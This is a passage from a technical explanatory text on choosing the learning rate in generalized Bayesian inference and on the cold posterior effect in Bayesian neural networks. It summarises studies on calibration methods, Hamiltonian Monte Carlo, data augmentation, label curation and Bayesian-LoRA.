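A threshold θ misclassifies a patient who is above it but does not feel better, or below it but does. Each misclassified patient multiplies the weight of θ by e^(−η). This posterior has the right target whatever the shape of the curve.

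The next table compares the logistic model with the Gibbs posterior. Each entry gives the coverage of 95% intervals, with their average length in parentheses.

| True curve | Patients | Logistic, bootstrap calibration | Gibbs, bootstrap calibration | Gibbs, SafeBayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to logistic | 100 | 94% (0.88) | 95% (1.58) | 81% (0.91) |
| Nearest to logistic | 400 | 91% (0.42) | 95% (0.97) | 59% (0.38) |
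| Farthest from logistic | 100 | 74% (1.41) | 97% (3.08) | 80% (1.54) |
| Farthest from logistic | 400 | 24% (0.69) | 96% (1.95) | 62% (0.54) |

The right loss still needed a suitable learning rate. SafeBayes gave rates of 0.95 or higher on average, and its coverage fell as the sample grew. Bootstrap calibration gave much lower rates, which fell from about 0.5 with 100 patients to 0.3 with 400 when the true curve was nearest to logistic. A falling rate makes sense here because the posterior has to narrow more slowly than it would with a smooth loss. The number of errors jumps whenever the threshold passes a patient, and an estimate that minimizes such a count converges more slowly. The other two rules require derivatives, which this loss does not have.

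The Gibbs posterior got its coverage with intervals about two to three times as long as the logistic ones, and its point estimates were usually worse too. With bootstrap calibration, its mean squared error was lower than the logistic model's in only one of the nine settings, the one with the worst logistic model and the most data. In that setting, the learning rate chosen by SafeBayes gave a much better point estimate than the one chosen by bootstrap calibration, with a mean squared error of 0.08 against 0.19, but its intervals had only 62% coverage.

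Grünwald and van Ommen similarly recommend tempering only for tasks at which the closest hypothesis is good, such as predicting with small squared error in a linear model. For other tasks, they advise building a new model or constructing a likelihood from the loss that matters. They state in the supplement that neither SafeBayes nor any other choice of learning rate can handle some kinds of misspecification.

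### Faster calibration

Two newer methods aim at the right posterior spread without the many fits that bootstrap calibration needs. Onizuka's formulas are

η = tr(V) / tr(K)

and

η = d / tr(K V⁻¹)

where d is the number of parameters. The first minimizes the Fisher divergence, a measure of how much the slopes of two log densities differ, between the large-sample tempered posterior and a normal distribution with the sandwich covariance. The second minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the same two distributions. Neither formula inverts K, and Onizuka proves that the first never gives a higher rate than the trace formula.

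In simulations with the same kind of uneven noise as Wu and Martin's, 95% regions based on 100 observations had 91.9% coverage under the first formula and 45.3% under the trace formula. With 1,000 observations, coverage was 92.2% and 78.6%. Coverage under the first formula barely got closer to 95% with more data, as one would expect if the coefficients need different rates.

Onizuka also timed the methods on real data. For a regression on the prices of 88 houses, the first formula took 0.2 seconds and bootstrap calibration took over two minutes. For a Poisson regression on the publications of 915 biochemists, the times were about 2 seconds and 26 minutes. The learning rates were 0.71 and 0.55 for the houses, and 0.32 and 0.45 for the biochemists. Nobody knows the true process behind these datasets, so the comparison can't show which rate was better.

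Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, avoids estimating V and K altogether. The analyst first decides on a single quantity of interest, g(θ), such as one coefficient. The *infinitesimal jackknife* then estimates how much the posterior mean of g would vary across datasets, by working out how far it would move if each observation had slightly more weight. The procedure is:

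1. Compute a trial posterior at any reasonable rate η, and let U be the variance of g(θ) in it.
2. For each observation i, compute c_i, the covariance across posterior draws between g(θ) and the loss on that observation.
3. Compute W = η² × sum of (c_i − average c)², which estimates the variance of the posterior mean across datasets.
4. Multiply η by U/W and compute the final posterior at the new rate.

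In the example with the wrong variance, starting at η = 1 gives a posterior variance U of 0.01. Each c_i is −(x_i − x̄)/100, and with a sample variance of 4 the sum of their squares, W, is about 0.04. The new rate is 0.01/0.04, or 1/4, which is the ideal rate. Starting at η = 1/2 gives U = 0.02 and the same W, so the new rate is 1/2 × 0.02/0.04, again 1/4. Tanaka proves that in large samples a single update is enough from any starting rate within a fixed range.

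The method needs two posteriors, whereas bootstrap calibration typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 in Tanaka's simulations. The intervals had similar lengths, and coverage was generally near 95%, although it fell somewhat short in quantile regression, which estimates a quantile such as the median. A second update helped in some small samples but not reliably. The method also works with some losses that have corners, for which Onizuka's formulas would need a separate way to estimate the curvature. Tanaka's guarantees cover such losses only if they are convex, which excludes the misclassification count in the threshold problem.

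Choosing one quantity in advance avoids the compromise between parameters, but the learning rate, and therefore the whole posterior, then depends on which quantity is chosen. With the two instruments from the section on credible intervals, the analyst would get η = 1/4 for instrument A and η = 4 for instrument B. Each interval would have the right width, but no single posterior would describe the analyst's beliefs about both instruments.

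### Putting a prior on the learning rate

A Bayesian cannot simply give η its own prior and learn it from the same data as θ. For discrete data the likelihood is a probability, and raising a probability to a smaller power never lowers it, so η = 0 would always seem to fit best. The analyst could rescale the tempered likelihood so that its probabilities add up to one, but this creates a different model. In the normal example, η would become the inverse of an unknown noise variance. Rescaling is a good fix in that example, but Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that it has no general justification.

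Grünwald and van Ommen tested a related shortcut, *empirical Bayes*, which picks the setting that makes the observed data most probable. In their regression with a fixed number of predictors, tempering affects the estimated coefficients in the same way as tightening the prior. Choosing the tightness by empirical Bayes worked best of all the methods tested when the model was correct, but it failed badly when the model was wrong.

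Lee and colleagues instead divide the data in two. They compute tempered posteriors for θ from a training set and use a separate calibration set to update a prior on η. They offer two versions of this update:

- The *pooled* version judges each η by the probability that its posterior predictive gives to the whole calibration set at once. With a large calibration set, this favors posteriors that put high density on the closest hypothesis.
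- The *product* version forecasts each calibration observation separately and multiplies the probabilities. This favors posteriors that forecast single observations well.

The two versions can disagree sharply. Suppose the analyst in the example has 100 training observations and a practically unlimited calibration set. The product version favors η of about 1/300, the same rate as cross-validation, because it tries to correct the forecast variance. The pooled version favors

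η = 1 / (100 × (x̄ − true mean)²)

If x̄ is off by 0.2, its typical error, this gives the ideal rate of 1/4. But if x̄ is off by only 0.05, the rate is 4, and if it is off by 0.4, the rate is 1/16. With so much calibration data, the pooled version measures the error of this particular x̄ rather than the usual error of sample means, so it is not tuned for coverage over repeated datasets. An analyst with that much extra data could also use it to estimate the mean directly.

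The method seems more useful when the calibration set is small, because it can then include uncertainty about η in the conclusions. It can also learn η together with other settings, such as how strongly the loss discounts outliers. Most of Lee and colleagues' examples combine several datasets. Their posteriors outperformed ordinary Bayes on simulated test data, and the method chose optimal or nearly optimal settings in a large analysis of word meanings in texts.

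### A predictive check that cannot choose η

Zafar and Nicholls's rule chooses the smallest η that passes a posterior predictive check, and it needs no held-out data. For each η, the analyst computes the log-likelihood of the real data at the posterior mean. The analyst then draws values of θ from the tempered posterior, simulates a dataset from the ordinary model at each value, and computes the log-likelihood of each simulated dataset at the value that generated it. η passes if at least 10% of the simulated datasets have a lower log-likelihood than the real one.

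Le's proof shows why this check cannot identify η in a linear regression with normal noise and standard uninformative priors. If the noise variance is fixed and the prior on the coefficients is flat, the posterior mean is the least-squares estimate at every η, so the fit to the real data never changes. Each simulated dataset consists of fresh noise around its own θ, so the distribution of its fit does not depend on η either. The share that fit worse is

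P( χ²ₙ > RSS / σ₀² )

where χ²ₙ is the sum of n squared standard normal variables, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and σ₀² is the assumed variance. The learning rate does not appear.

In the example with the wrong variance, RSS/σ₀² is about 400 for 100 observations, so almost no simulated dataset fits worse than the real one and every η fails. When the true variance is 1/4, the ratio is about 25 and every η passes, so the rule returns the smallest η on the grid, although the ideal η is 4.

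If the analyst also estimates the noise variance, both the estimate and the variances drawn from the posterior are proportional to RSS, so RSS cancels out of the comparison. The selected rate therefore doesn't depend on the observations, and is typically the smallest on the grid for which the calculation is possible.

In Le's simulations with 80 observations and three coefficients, that rate was 0.1. The resulting 90% forecast intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from ordinary Bayes. This happened whether the noise was normal, heavy-tailed or contaminated.

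An informative prior makes the check respond to the data again, because a lower η then pulls the posterior mean toward the prior. But Le argues that the check then detects disagreement between the prior and the data, which is not the same as a wrong model. The proof does not apply to the complex model of changing word meanings for which Zafar and Nicholls reported promising results. For models close to a normal linear regression, Le suggests calculating the check's result at every candidate η before fitting anything, and using a different rule if every η would pass.

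## Neural network experiments: the cold posterior effect

In experiments, neural networks have often forecast better when researchers sharpened the posterior to a temperature T well below 1, which means a learning rate η well above 1. This is called the *cold posterior effect*. The usual remedy for a false model is the opposite, an η below 1, which gives the evidence less weight. The effect is clear in image classifiers that train on randomly altered copies of their images, and it mostly disappears without those copies. But it has also appeared in a game-playing agent that used no altered data.

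### Sampling a posterior over networks

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Its behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training usually means finding one good setting of the weights by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and changes the weights slightly to fit that batch better. One pass through the training data is an *epoch*.

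A *Bayesian neural network* instead has a prior over the weights and ends up with a posterior over them. To make a forecast, it averages the forecasts of many networks drawn from that posterior. Researchers in this field usually write the posterior in terms of an energy:

U(θ) = −log likelihood(θ) − log prior(θ)

posterior(θ) at temperature T ∝ exp( −U(θ)/T )

If one setting of the weights has an energy 1 lower than another, the ordinary posterior gives it e, or about 2.7, times the density. At T = 0.1 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Each training example then counts ten times. The temperature also applies to the prior, so a normal prior with variance 1 becomes one with variance 0.1.

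No formula gives this posterior for a network of useful size, so researchers sample from it with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. These procedures move randomly through the possible weights and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The versions that need less computation take SGD steps, as in ordinary training, but add random noise to each one, with variance proportional to T. The noise vanishes at T = 0, so lowering the temperature moves the procedure from Bayesian inference toward ordinary training.

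### The original finding

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested this on two standard tasks. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, to classify images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They also trained a CNN-LSTM to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in the IMDB dataset. They averaged the forecasts of 27 sampled networks for the images and 7 for the reviews.

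They measured accuracy, log-loss and calibration error. *Log-loss*, also called cross-entropy, is the average logarithmic score from earlier sections, computed with natural logarithms. Lower is better, and a log-loss of 0.36 corresponds to a typical probability of about 70% for the correct label.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior had an accuracy of 88.2% and a log-loss of 0.358, while a single network trained by SGD had an accuracy of 92.2%. Both accuracy and log-loss improved markedly once T was below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged networks did better than the ordinary posterior and the single SGD network. Calibration error and the Brier score also fell as T decreased.

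On the film reviews, the ordinary posterior had an accuracy of 82.0% and a log-loss of 0.425, again worse than SGD. Accuracy and log-loss were best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2, and cooling again reduced calibration error. The comparison on this task somewhat favors SGD, because Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test-set result from any epoch. They did so because SGD began to overfit after about ten epochs.

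Other researchers had been using cold posteriors for years, often with little comment. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that used temperatures ranging from 1/5 to below 1/1,000, one because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

Wenzel and colleagues point out that statisticians who temper because the model is wrong use temperatures above 1. In the earlier example with the wrong variance, the right learning rate was 1/4, or a temperature of 4, while a network at T = 0.01 has a learning rate of 100. The size of the effect is also surprising, because when a simpler model's posterior concentrates on one hypothesis in large samples, tempering barely changes the forecasts.

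### Was the sampler accurate?

A bad result at T = 1 might come from inaccurate sampling of the posterior, so Wenzel and colleagues ran several checks. Their sampler gives every weight a momentum, like that of a moving particle, and in theory the momenta have an exact distribution at a given temperature. If the simulation is accurate, a summary of the momenta for each part of the network should fall within a known range 99% of the time. It did 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95.4% on the reviews.

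Getting that result on the reviews required two refinements: small steps at the end of each sampling cycle and separate scaling for each layer. Without the scaling, accuracy at T = 1 fell from 82% to 51%, which is little better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the same refinements improved the simulation but changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The researchers also compared their sampler with a slower, more exact one on networks with ten units per layer and 100 artificial data points. They generated the data from the model itself, so T = 1 should have been best, and it was with both samplers. They also estimated that drawing infinitely many networks from the ordinary posterior on CIFAR-10 would lower its log-loss only from about 0.36 to 0.34, too little to fix its poor performance.

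These checks make a gross failure of the sampler unlikely, but they do not rule out smaller errors. The sampler can miss important regions of the posterior even when its momenta are correctly distributed, and the comparison with the exact method covered only tiny networks.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at full scale

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the more exact method, *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, on networks of practical size. The method treats the weights as a particle's position, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion across the energy surface, using the whole training set at every step rather than a small batch. It then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for simulation errors.

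On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The researchers ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each, and kept the next 240. This took over 60 million epochs of computation, more than 100,000 times the 500 epochs they used to train a single network by SGD. They intended the method as a tool for measurement and say it is impractical for most real uses.

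Even this much computation did not explore the posterior perfectly, and some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. The predictions agreed much better. A standard test found little difference between chains for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews.

At T = 1 and without altered images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for a *deep ensemble*, an average of 50 separately trained SGD networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had the best log-loss of the methods tested on CIFAR-10, on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, and on the film reviews.

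The calibration results were less one-sided. SGD had the worst calibration error, and the other methods had similar errors. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior was somewhat underconfident (it was right more often than its probabilities implied), and the deep ensemble was better calibrated. Individual networks drawn from the posterior could be badly overconfident. For some test images, one network gave the correct label a probability near 1 and another gave it a probability near 0. Averaging the networks' predictions produced moderate probabilities that were much better calibrated than those of the individual networks.

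Izmailov and colleagues then varied the temperature from 0.03 to 10 on the film reviews. Accuracy and log-loss were both best at T = 1, but calibration error was slightly lower at colder temperatures. The ordinary posterior beat SGD and a deep ensemble on all three measures.

This contradicts the earlier result on the same task. Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' published code with its default settings. At T = 1, they got an accuracy of 85.5% and a log-loss of 0.35, much better than the published figures. The evidence for a cold posterior effect on the film reviews is therefore weak.

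### With and without altered images

The effect did replicate on CIFAR-10. Wenzel and colleagues had used *data augmentation*, a common technique that randomly flips and shifts each image whenever it appears in training. Izmailov and colleagues reran the published code with and without it. They also tried two forms of normalization, which rescales signals inside the network. Batch normalization makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, while filter response normalization does not.

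| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-loss, T = 1 | Log-loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

With data augmentation, cooling to T = 0.1 raised accuracy by about four points and reduced log-loss by about a quarter, but without it, cooling made both worse. The type of normalization did not change this pattern. The comparison did not include calibration error.

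Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, removing both augmentation and batch normalization, with a less clear result. Accuracy was 87.1% at T = 1 and 87.8% at about T = 0.02, while log-loss was 0.39 at both. The later study used nearly the same setup but found a loss of more than three points instead of a small gain, and nobody has explained the difference. In both studies, most of the benefit of cooling disappears without augmentation.

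Experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo have not settled the question for CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature only on the film reviews, and they never used the method with augmentation, because random changes to the images would make the energy random too. Their finding that the ordinary posterior beats SGD also comes from a comparison without augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues trained an SGD network on flipped and shifted images, and it reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, though the networks and training sets differed slightly. Cooling helps most with augmentation, which people normally use when they want the best image classifier.

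The long runs also provided a better check on the faster sampler. At T = 1 without augmentation, Izmailov and colleagues found that a sampler of the kind used in the original experiments predicted the same label as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for 91% of test images, while separate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains agreed with each other on 94%. The faster sampler's accuracy was 87.5%, about two points below that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The sampler may therefore have caused some of the poor performance at T = 1 in the original experiments after all.

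### Corrupted images

Many researchers had hoped that Bayesian averaging would help most when test cases differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The next table gives accuracy for networks trained on uncorrupted images, with all Bayesian methods run at T = 1.

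| Method | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Sampler of the kind Wenzel and colleagues used | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| Simple noisy SGD sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell from first place to last when the images were corrupted. Its log-loss was also poor on most kinds of corruption, while its calibration error was sometimes lower and sometimes higher than that of other methods. The samplers that followed the true posterior less closely performed better on corrupted images. Good performance on these images is therefore no evidence that a method has found the right posterior, and Izmailov and colleagues suggest it may indicate that the method has not.

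Cooling seems to help here even without augmentation. In a smaller experiment, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and added noise to the test images. At one high level of noise, a single SGD network was right about 60% of the time, and a single network from the ordinary posterior only about 20%. At T = 0.001, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did about as well as SGD. They expect the same on CIFAR-10-C but did not test it. The MNIST experiment measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether the colder posterior's uncertainty was a better guide to its errors.

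### A game-playing agent

*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) later found a cold posterior effect without data augmentation. The experiment used *deep Q-learning*, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each available action. The Bayesian agent kept ten sampling chains, regularly drew one network from them, and took the actions that this network rated highest. This makes the agent explore, because different networks favor different actions while it is uncertain.

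The researchers tried five temperatures from 0 to 1 on four simplified Atari games, with 50 runs for each temperature. Colder agents generally earned more reward, even on Breakout, where the researchers had tuned the agent's settings to work well at T = 1. The coldest agents also did better on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration, even though a cold posterior understates uncertainty and so might make an agent explore too little. At T = 0 the agent still had ten separately trained networks, so it kept some variety.

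This result shows that augmentation cannot be the only cause of cold posterior effects, and van der Vaart and colleagues narrowed the gap by choosing better priors. But the experiment measured only reward, which depends on exploration as well as on the accuracy of the network's estimates, so it provides no evidence about log-loss or calibration. The agent also collected new data as it learned, so the posterior kept changing while the chains were sampling from it, and sampling errors may explain part of the effect.

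### Newer methods that do not rely on cooling

Some recent work tries to get better forecasts by improving the sampler. In *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) address the tendency of low-compute samplers to draw networks that are too much alike. During sampling, they replace each weight matrix with a product of several matrices, which lets the sampler move further between draws. Afterward they multiply the matrices back together, so the finished network is no slower to use. They report more varied samples and better uncertainty estimates than other low-compute samplers gave on image tasks, and present the method as an alternative to tempering. They also acknowledge that deep ensembles usually beat the standard low-compute samplers on both accuracy and uncertainty when training time is no concern.

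For large language models, researchers often apply Bayesian methods only to a small set of added weights. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, adapts a trained model to a new task by keeping its original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) learn an approximate posterior over those two matrices and average the forecasts made with several draws from it.

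Their training objective has no temperature, so the likelihood and the divergence from the prior both get full weight, which corresponds to η = 1. They also modify the likelihood slightly with *label smoothing*, which discourages overconfidence by training the model toward a probability somewhat below 100% for the correct answer.

The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on three sets of questions. WinoGrande tests common sense, ARC-C has hard school science questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short texts. For comparison, the table also includes temperature scaling, the adjustment of finished forecasts described earlier.

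| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (small) | Ordinary LoRA | 68.0% | 2.75 | 30.8 |
| | Temperature scaling | 67.0% | 0.68 | 12.8 |
| | Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 0.79 | 4.9 |
| ARC-C | Ordinary LoRA | 64.9% | 1.64 | 26.1 |
| | Temperature scaling | 64.9% | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| | Bayesian-LoRA | 68.9% | 0.77 | 9.2 |
| BoolQ | Ordinary LoRA | 85.8% | 0.43 | 7.4 |
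| | Temperature scaling | 85.8% | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| | Bayesian-LoRA | 86.1% | 0.29 | 2.1 |

(Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so the difference of one point on WinoGrande presumably comes from separate training runs.)

Bayesian-LoRA improved on ordinary LoRA by every measure, but the gains in log-loss and calibration were much larger than those in accuracy. Compared with temperature scaling, it had lower calibration error but higher log-loss on WinoGrande, and the reverse was true on ARC-C. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so a model that always assigned each answer a probability of 50% would have a log-loss of 0.69. If the reported score covers only those two answers, Bayesian-LoRA's 0.79 is worse than that, despite its 71% accuracy and low calibration error. A few very confident mistakes could explain the high log-loss.

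Lin and colleagues did not vary the temperature, so their results cannot show whether cooling would have helped. They came closest in an experiment on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, where they shrank the posterior's spread almost to zero, as also happens when T approaches zero.

| Version of Bayesian-LoRA | Accuracy | Log-loss | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.6% | 0.49 | 5.7 |
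| Simpler posterior shape | 79.0% | 0.58 | 5.8 |
| Simpler shape, almost no spread | 77.8% | 0.70 | 9.8 |

Simplifying the shape of the posterior reduced accuracy and raised log-loss but left calibration error almost unchanged. Also removing its spread raised calibration error by four points. At least in this case, good calibration depended on keeping some uncertainty about the weights.

Calibration still got worse on unfamiliar questions. Lin and colleagues took the models trained on OpenBookQA and tested them on exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. Calibration error rose from 5.7 points to between 11 and 20 for Bayesian-LoRA, and from 9.8 to between 34 and 38 for ordinary LoRA. In law, Bayesian-LoRA had lower log-loss than ordinary LoRA (1.42 against 2.12) and lower calibration error (17 points against 35), with about the same accuracy (38% against 37%). In engineering,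 its calibration error was also lower (20 points against 38), but so was its accuracy (37.5% against 41.2%).

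## Neural network experiments: competing explanations of the effect

According to most explanations of the cold posterior effect, a standard Bayesian neural network learns too little from each training label. It may treat reliable labels as noisy, divide one label among many altered copies of an image, or start from a prior that the data cannot outweigh. A learning rate η above 1, or equivalently a temperature T below 1, compensates for this. Experiments have produced the effect in each of these ways, so it probably has no single cause.

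### Labels that several people agreed on

The students who labeled CIFAR-10 were told to leave out doubtful images, and the dataset's creator then checked every label. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, argues that a label produced this way is stronger evidence than one person's opinion and that the likelihood should reflect this.

Suppose S people label each image x independently, and hypothesis θ gives probability p(y | x, θ) to any one of them choosing label y. The image enters the dataset only if all S agree. The probability that it enters with label y is a product of S equal factors:

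p(y | x, θ)^S

An analyst who trains with the ordinary likelihood counts only one of the S votes, while setting η = S counts them all. If one hypothesis gives "cat" a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%, a single vote for "cat" favors the first hypothesis by 1.5 to 1. With S = 3, the three votes together favor it by 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1.

Rejected images are evidence too. The probability that the S people disagree is

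1 − (sum over labels y of p(y | x, θ)^S)

With three labelers and two possible labels, the probability of rejecting an image is 27% under the 90% hypothesis and 72% under the 60% hypothesis, so a rejection favors the 60% hypothesis by about 2.7 to 1. The exact likelihood has a factor like this for every rejected image. Standard datasets omit those images, so η = S is only an approximation.

Aitchison checked this on simulated data. With the exact likelihood, including the rejected cases, T = 1 was best. When training and testing both excluded the rejected cases and used the ordinary likelihood, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S. When only training excluded them, the best temperature stayed near 1. The benefit of cooling therefore depends on testing with clear-cut cases, where confident forecasts score well. A network tuned on such cases could be overconfident about ambiguous images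 in use.

Aitchison ran a test on real data from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy. One dataset had 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and another had the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling reduced both log-loss and the error rate by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones.

Another test used CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained on one label per image showed a large cold posterior effect, while one trained on all the labels showed almost none. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Aitchison acknowledges, using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is nearly the same as tempering.

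Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, repeated the CIFAR-10H experiment with fewer labels per image and found that ten were enough to remove the effect. Counting a single, slightly smoothed label 50 times also helped to remove it, even though no additional people had labeled the image. The effect depended on the weight on the likelihood, which did not have to match the number of labelers.

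Noci and colleagues also found that T = 1 was close to best on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, when they trained without data augmentation. Both datasets were curated, so curation alone did not produce the effect there. They could produce it artificially by using copies of a trained network as labelers and discarding every image on which the copies disagreed. As in Aitchison's simulation, this worked only if they also filtered the test images.

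### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

Curation is one reason labels might be more reliable than a network's likelihood implies. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that a standard classifier has no setting for how noisy the data are, whereas an analyst doing regression can set a noise variance. The classifier's last step, the *softmax*, turns scores into label probabilities, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed label.

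To see how little one label can teach such a model, suppose that before training, every possible list of probabilities for an image's C labels is equally plausible. Observing one label then has the same effect as adding one count to a tally that started with one count for each label. The average probability of the observed label becomes

2 / (C + 1)

With 100 labels, the posterior average probability of the observed label is about 2%, even for an image the model has just trained on. Raising the likelihood to the power η adds η counts to that label instead of one, so the average becomes (1 + η) / (C + η), where C is the number of labels. At η = 100, or T = 0.01, it is 50.5%.

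The calculation exaggerates the problem because it treats each image separately. In a real network, the same weights determine the predictions for every image, so a thousand pictures of cats reinforce one another. Kapoor and colleagues note that the actual posterior may be more or less confident than these figures suggest, and that researchers know little about what a prior over weights implies for label probabilities.

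Their alternative to cooling, the *noisy Dirichlet model*, starts the tally with a small count α for each label. The average is then (α + 1) / (Cα + 1), which for 100 labels and α = 0.01 is again 50.5%. The likelihood is still the standard one, and the prior favors networks that are confident about the training images, whichever label they predict. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier was most accurate at T = 0.001. The noisy Dirichlet model was about equally accurate at all the temperatures tested, including T = 1, even with data augmentation.

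Making the likelihood sharper is not enough without such a prior. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, extends an earlier result that a tempered posterior is also an ordinary posterior in a different model. The new likelihood is

p(y | x, θ)^η / (sum over labels y′ of p(y′ | x, θ)^η)

and the new prior is the old one multiplied, for each training input x, by the sum in the denominator. The sums cancel, which leaves the tempered posterior. When η is above 1, the sum is largest for hypotheses that give some label a probability near 1, so the new prior favors confident networks.

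If a coin has an unknown probability w of heads, with a flat prior on w, and a single toss lands heads, the ordinary posterior has a mean of 67%. At η = 100 the tempered posterior is proportional to w^100 and has a mean of 99%. If the analyst uses the new likelihood but keeps the flat prior, the posterior can never become that sharp. As η grows, it approaches a uniform distribution between 50% and 100%, with a mean of 75%. The appendix to *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* reports that this likelihood did not remove the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 either.

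Two other results support the idea that cooling corrects for overstated noise. When Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the cold posterior effect weakened, and with enough random labels it reversed. Noci and colleagues cite work by Adlam, Snoek and Smith that found the effect in a type of regression when the model overstated the noise. The posterior in that regression has an exact formula, so sampling errors cannot explain the effect there.

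If temperature mainly stands in for label noise, an analyst should be able to estimate the temperature from the data. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* does this before any sampling, by fitting the sharpened likelihood above with η as an extra parameter. The resulting forecasts were about as good as those from trying many temperatures. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, finding the temperature took 35 minutes and sampling at that temperature took 327 minutes, while trying ten temperatures took 3,270 minutes.

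### Altered images that share one label

Data augmentation can make a network undercount labels even if the original likelihood was right. Suppose each image has K altered versions, and the sampler picks one at random whenever it uses the image. Averaged over many steps, each version contributes 1/K of its log-likelihood. Kapoor and colleagues show that the sampler therefore targets

prior(θ) × product over images i and versions j of p(yᵢ | version j of xᵢ, θ)^(1/K)

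This is a warm posterior, with a likelihood temperature of K, on a dataset that contains every version of every image. Setting T = 1/K would give each version the weight of a full label.

The right correction depends on how similar the versions are. If all K are identical, their shares add up to one full label and no correction is needed. If learning the label of one version doesn't affect the network's predictions for the others, the original image receives only 1/K of its label, and T = 1/K is correct. Flipped and shifted photographs are somewhere in between. Kapoor and colleagues illustrated the second case with a regression in which the altered inputs were too far from the originals to affect them. As the number of versions rose from one to four to ten, the fitted curve followed the original data less closely.

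They also tested a small neural network on points from two interlocking spirals. Each point had only a few mirror images, so they could include all of them in every calculation and use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Izmailov and colleagues had not combined this method with augmentation. Adding the mirror images made the network fit its training points worse, and cooling to T = 0.1 made the fit nearly perfect.

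This explains why the effect mostly disappears when researchers turn augmentation off, but some evidence does not fit. Nabarro and colleagues, whose study Kapoor and colleagues discuss in their appendix, averaged the network's forecasts over the altered versions of each image before computing the likelihood. That gives a valid likelihood for augmented data, yet the cold posterior effect remained. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still be a bad description of how people label images, since nobody looks at every altered version first. The reply is reasonable, but it returns to label noise as the explanation instead of augmentation. Augmentation also cannot explain why the game-playing agent did better at low temperatures, since that agent used no augmentation.

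### Priors that the data do not wash out

In the coin example at the start, 200 tosses were enough to outweigh a very bad prior. A neural network often has at least as many weights as training examples, so its prior can keep influencing the posterior. The usual prior, an independent normal distribution for each weight, is convenient but may favor functions that nobody would expect.

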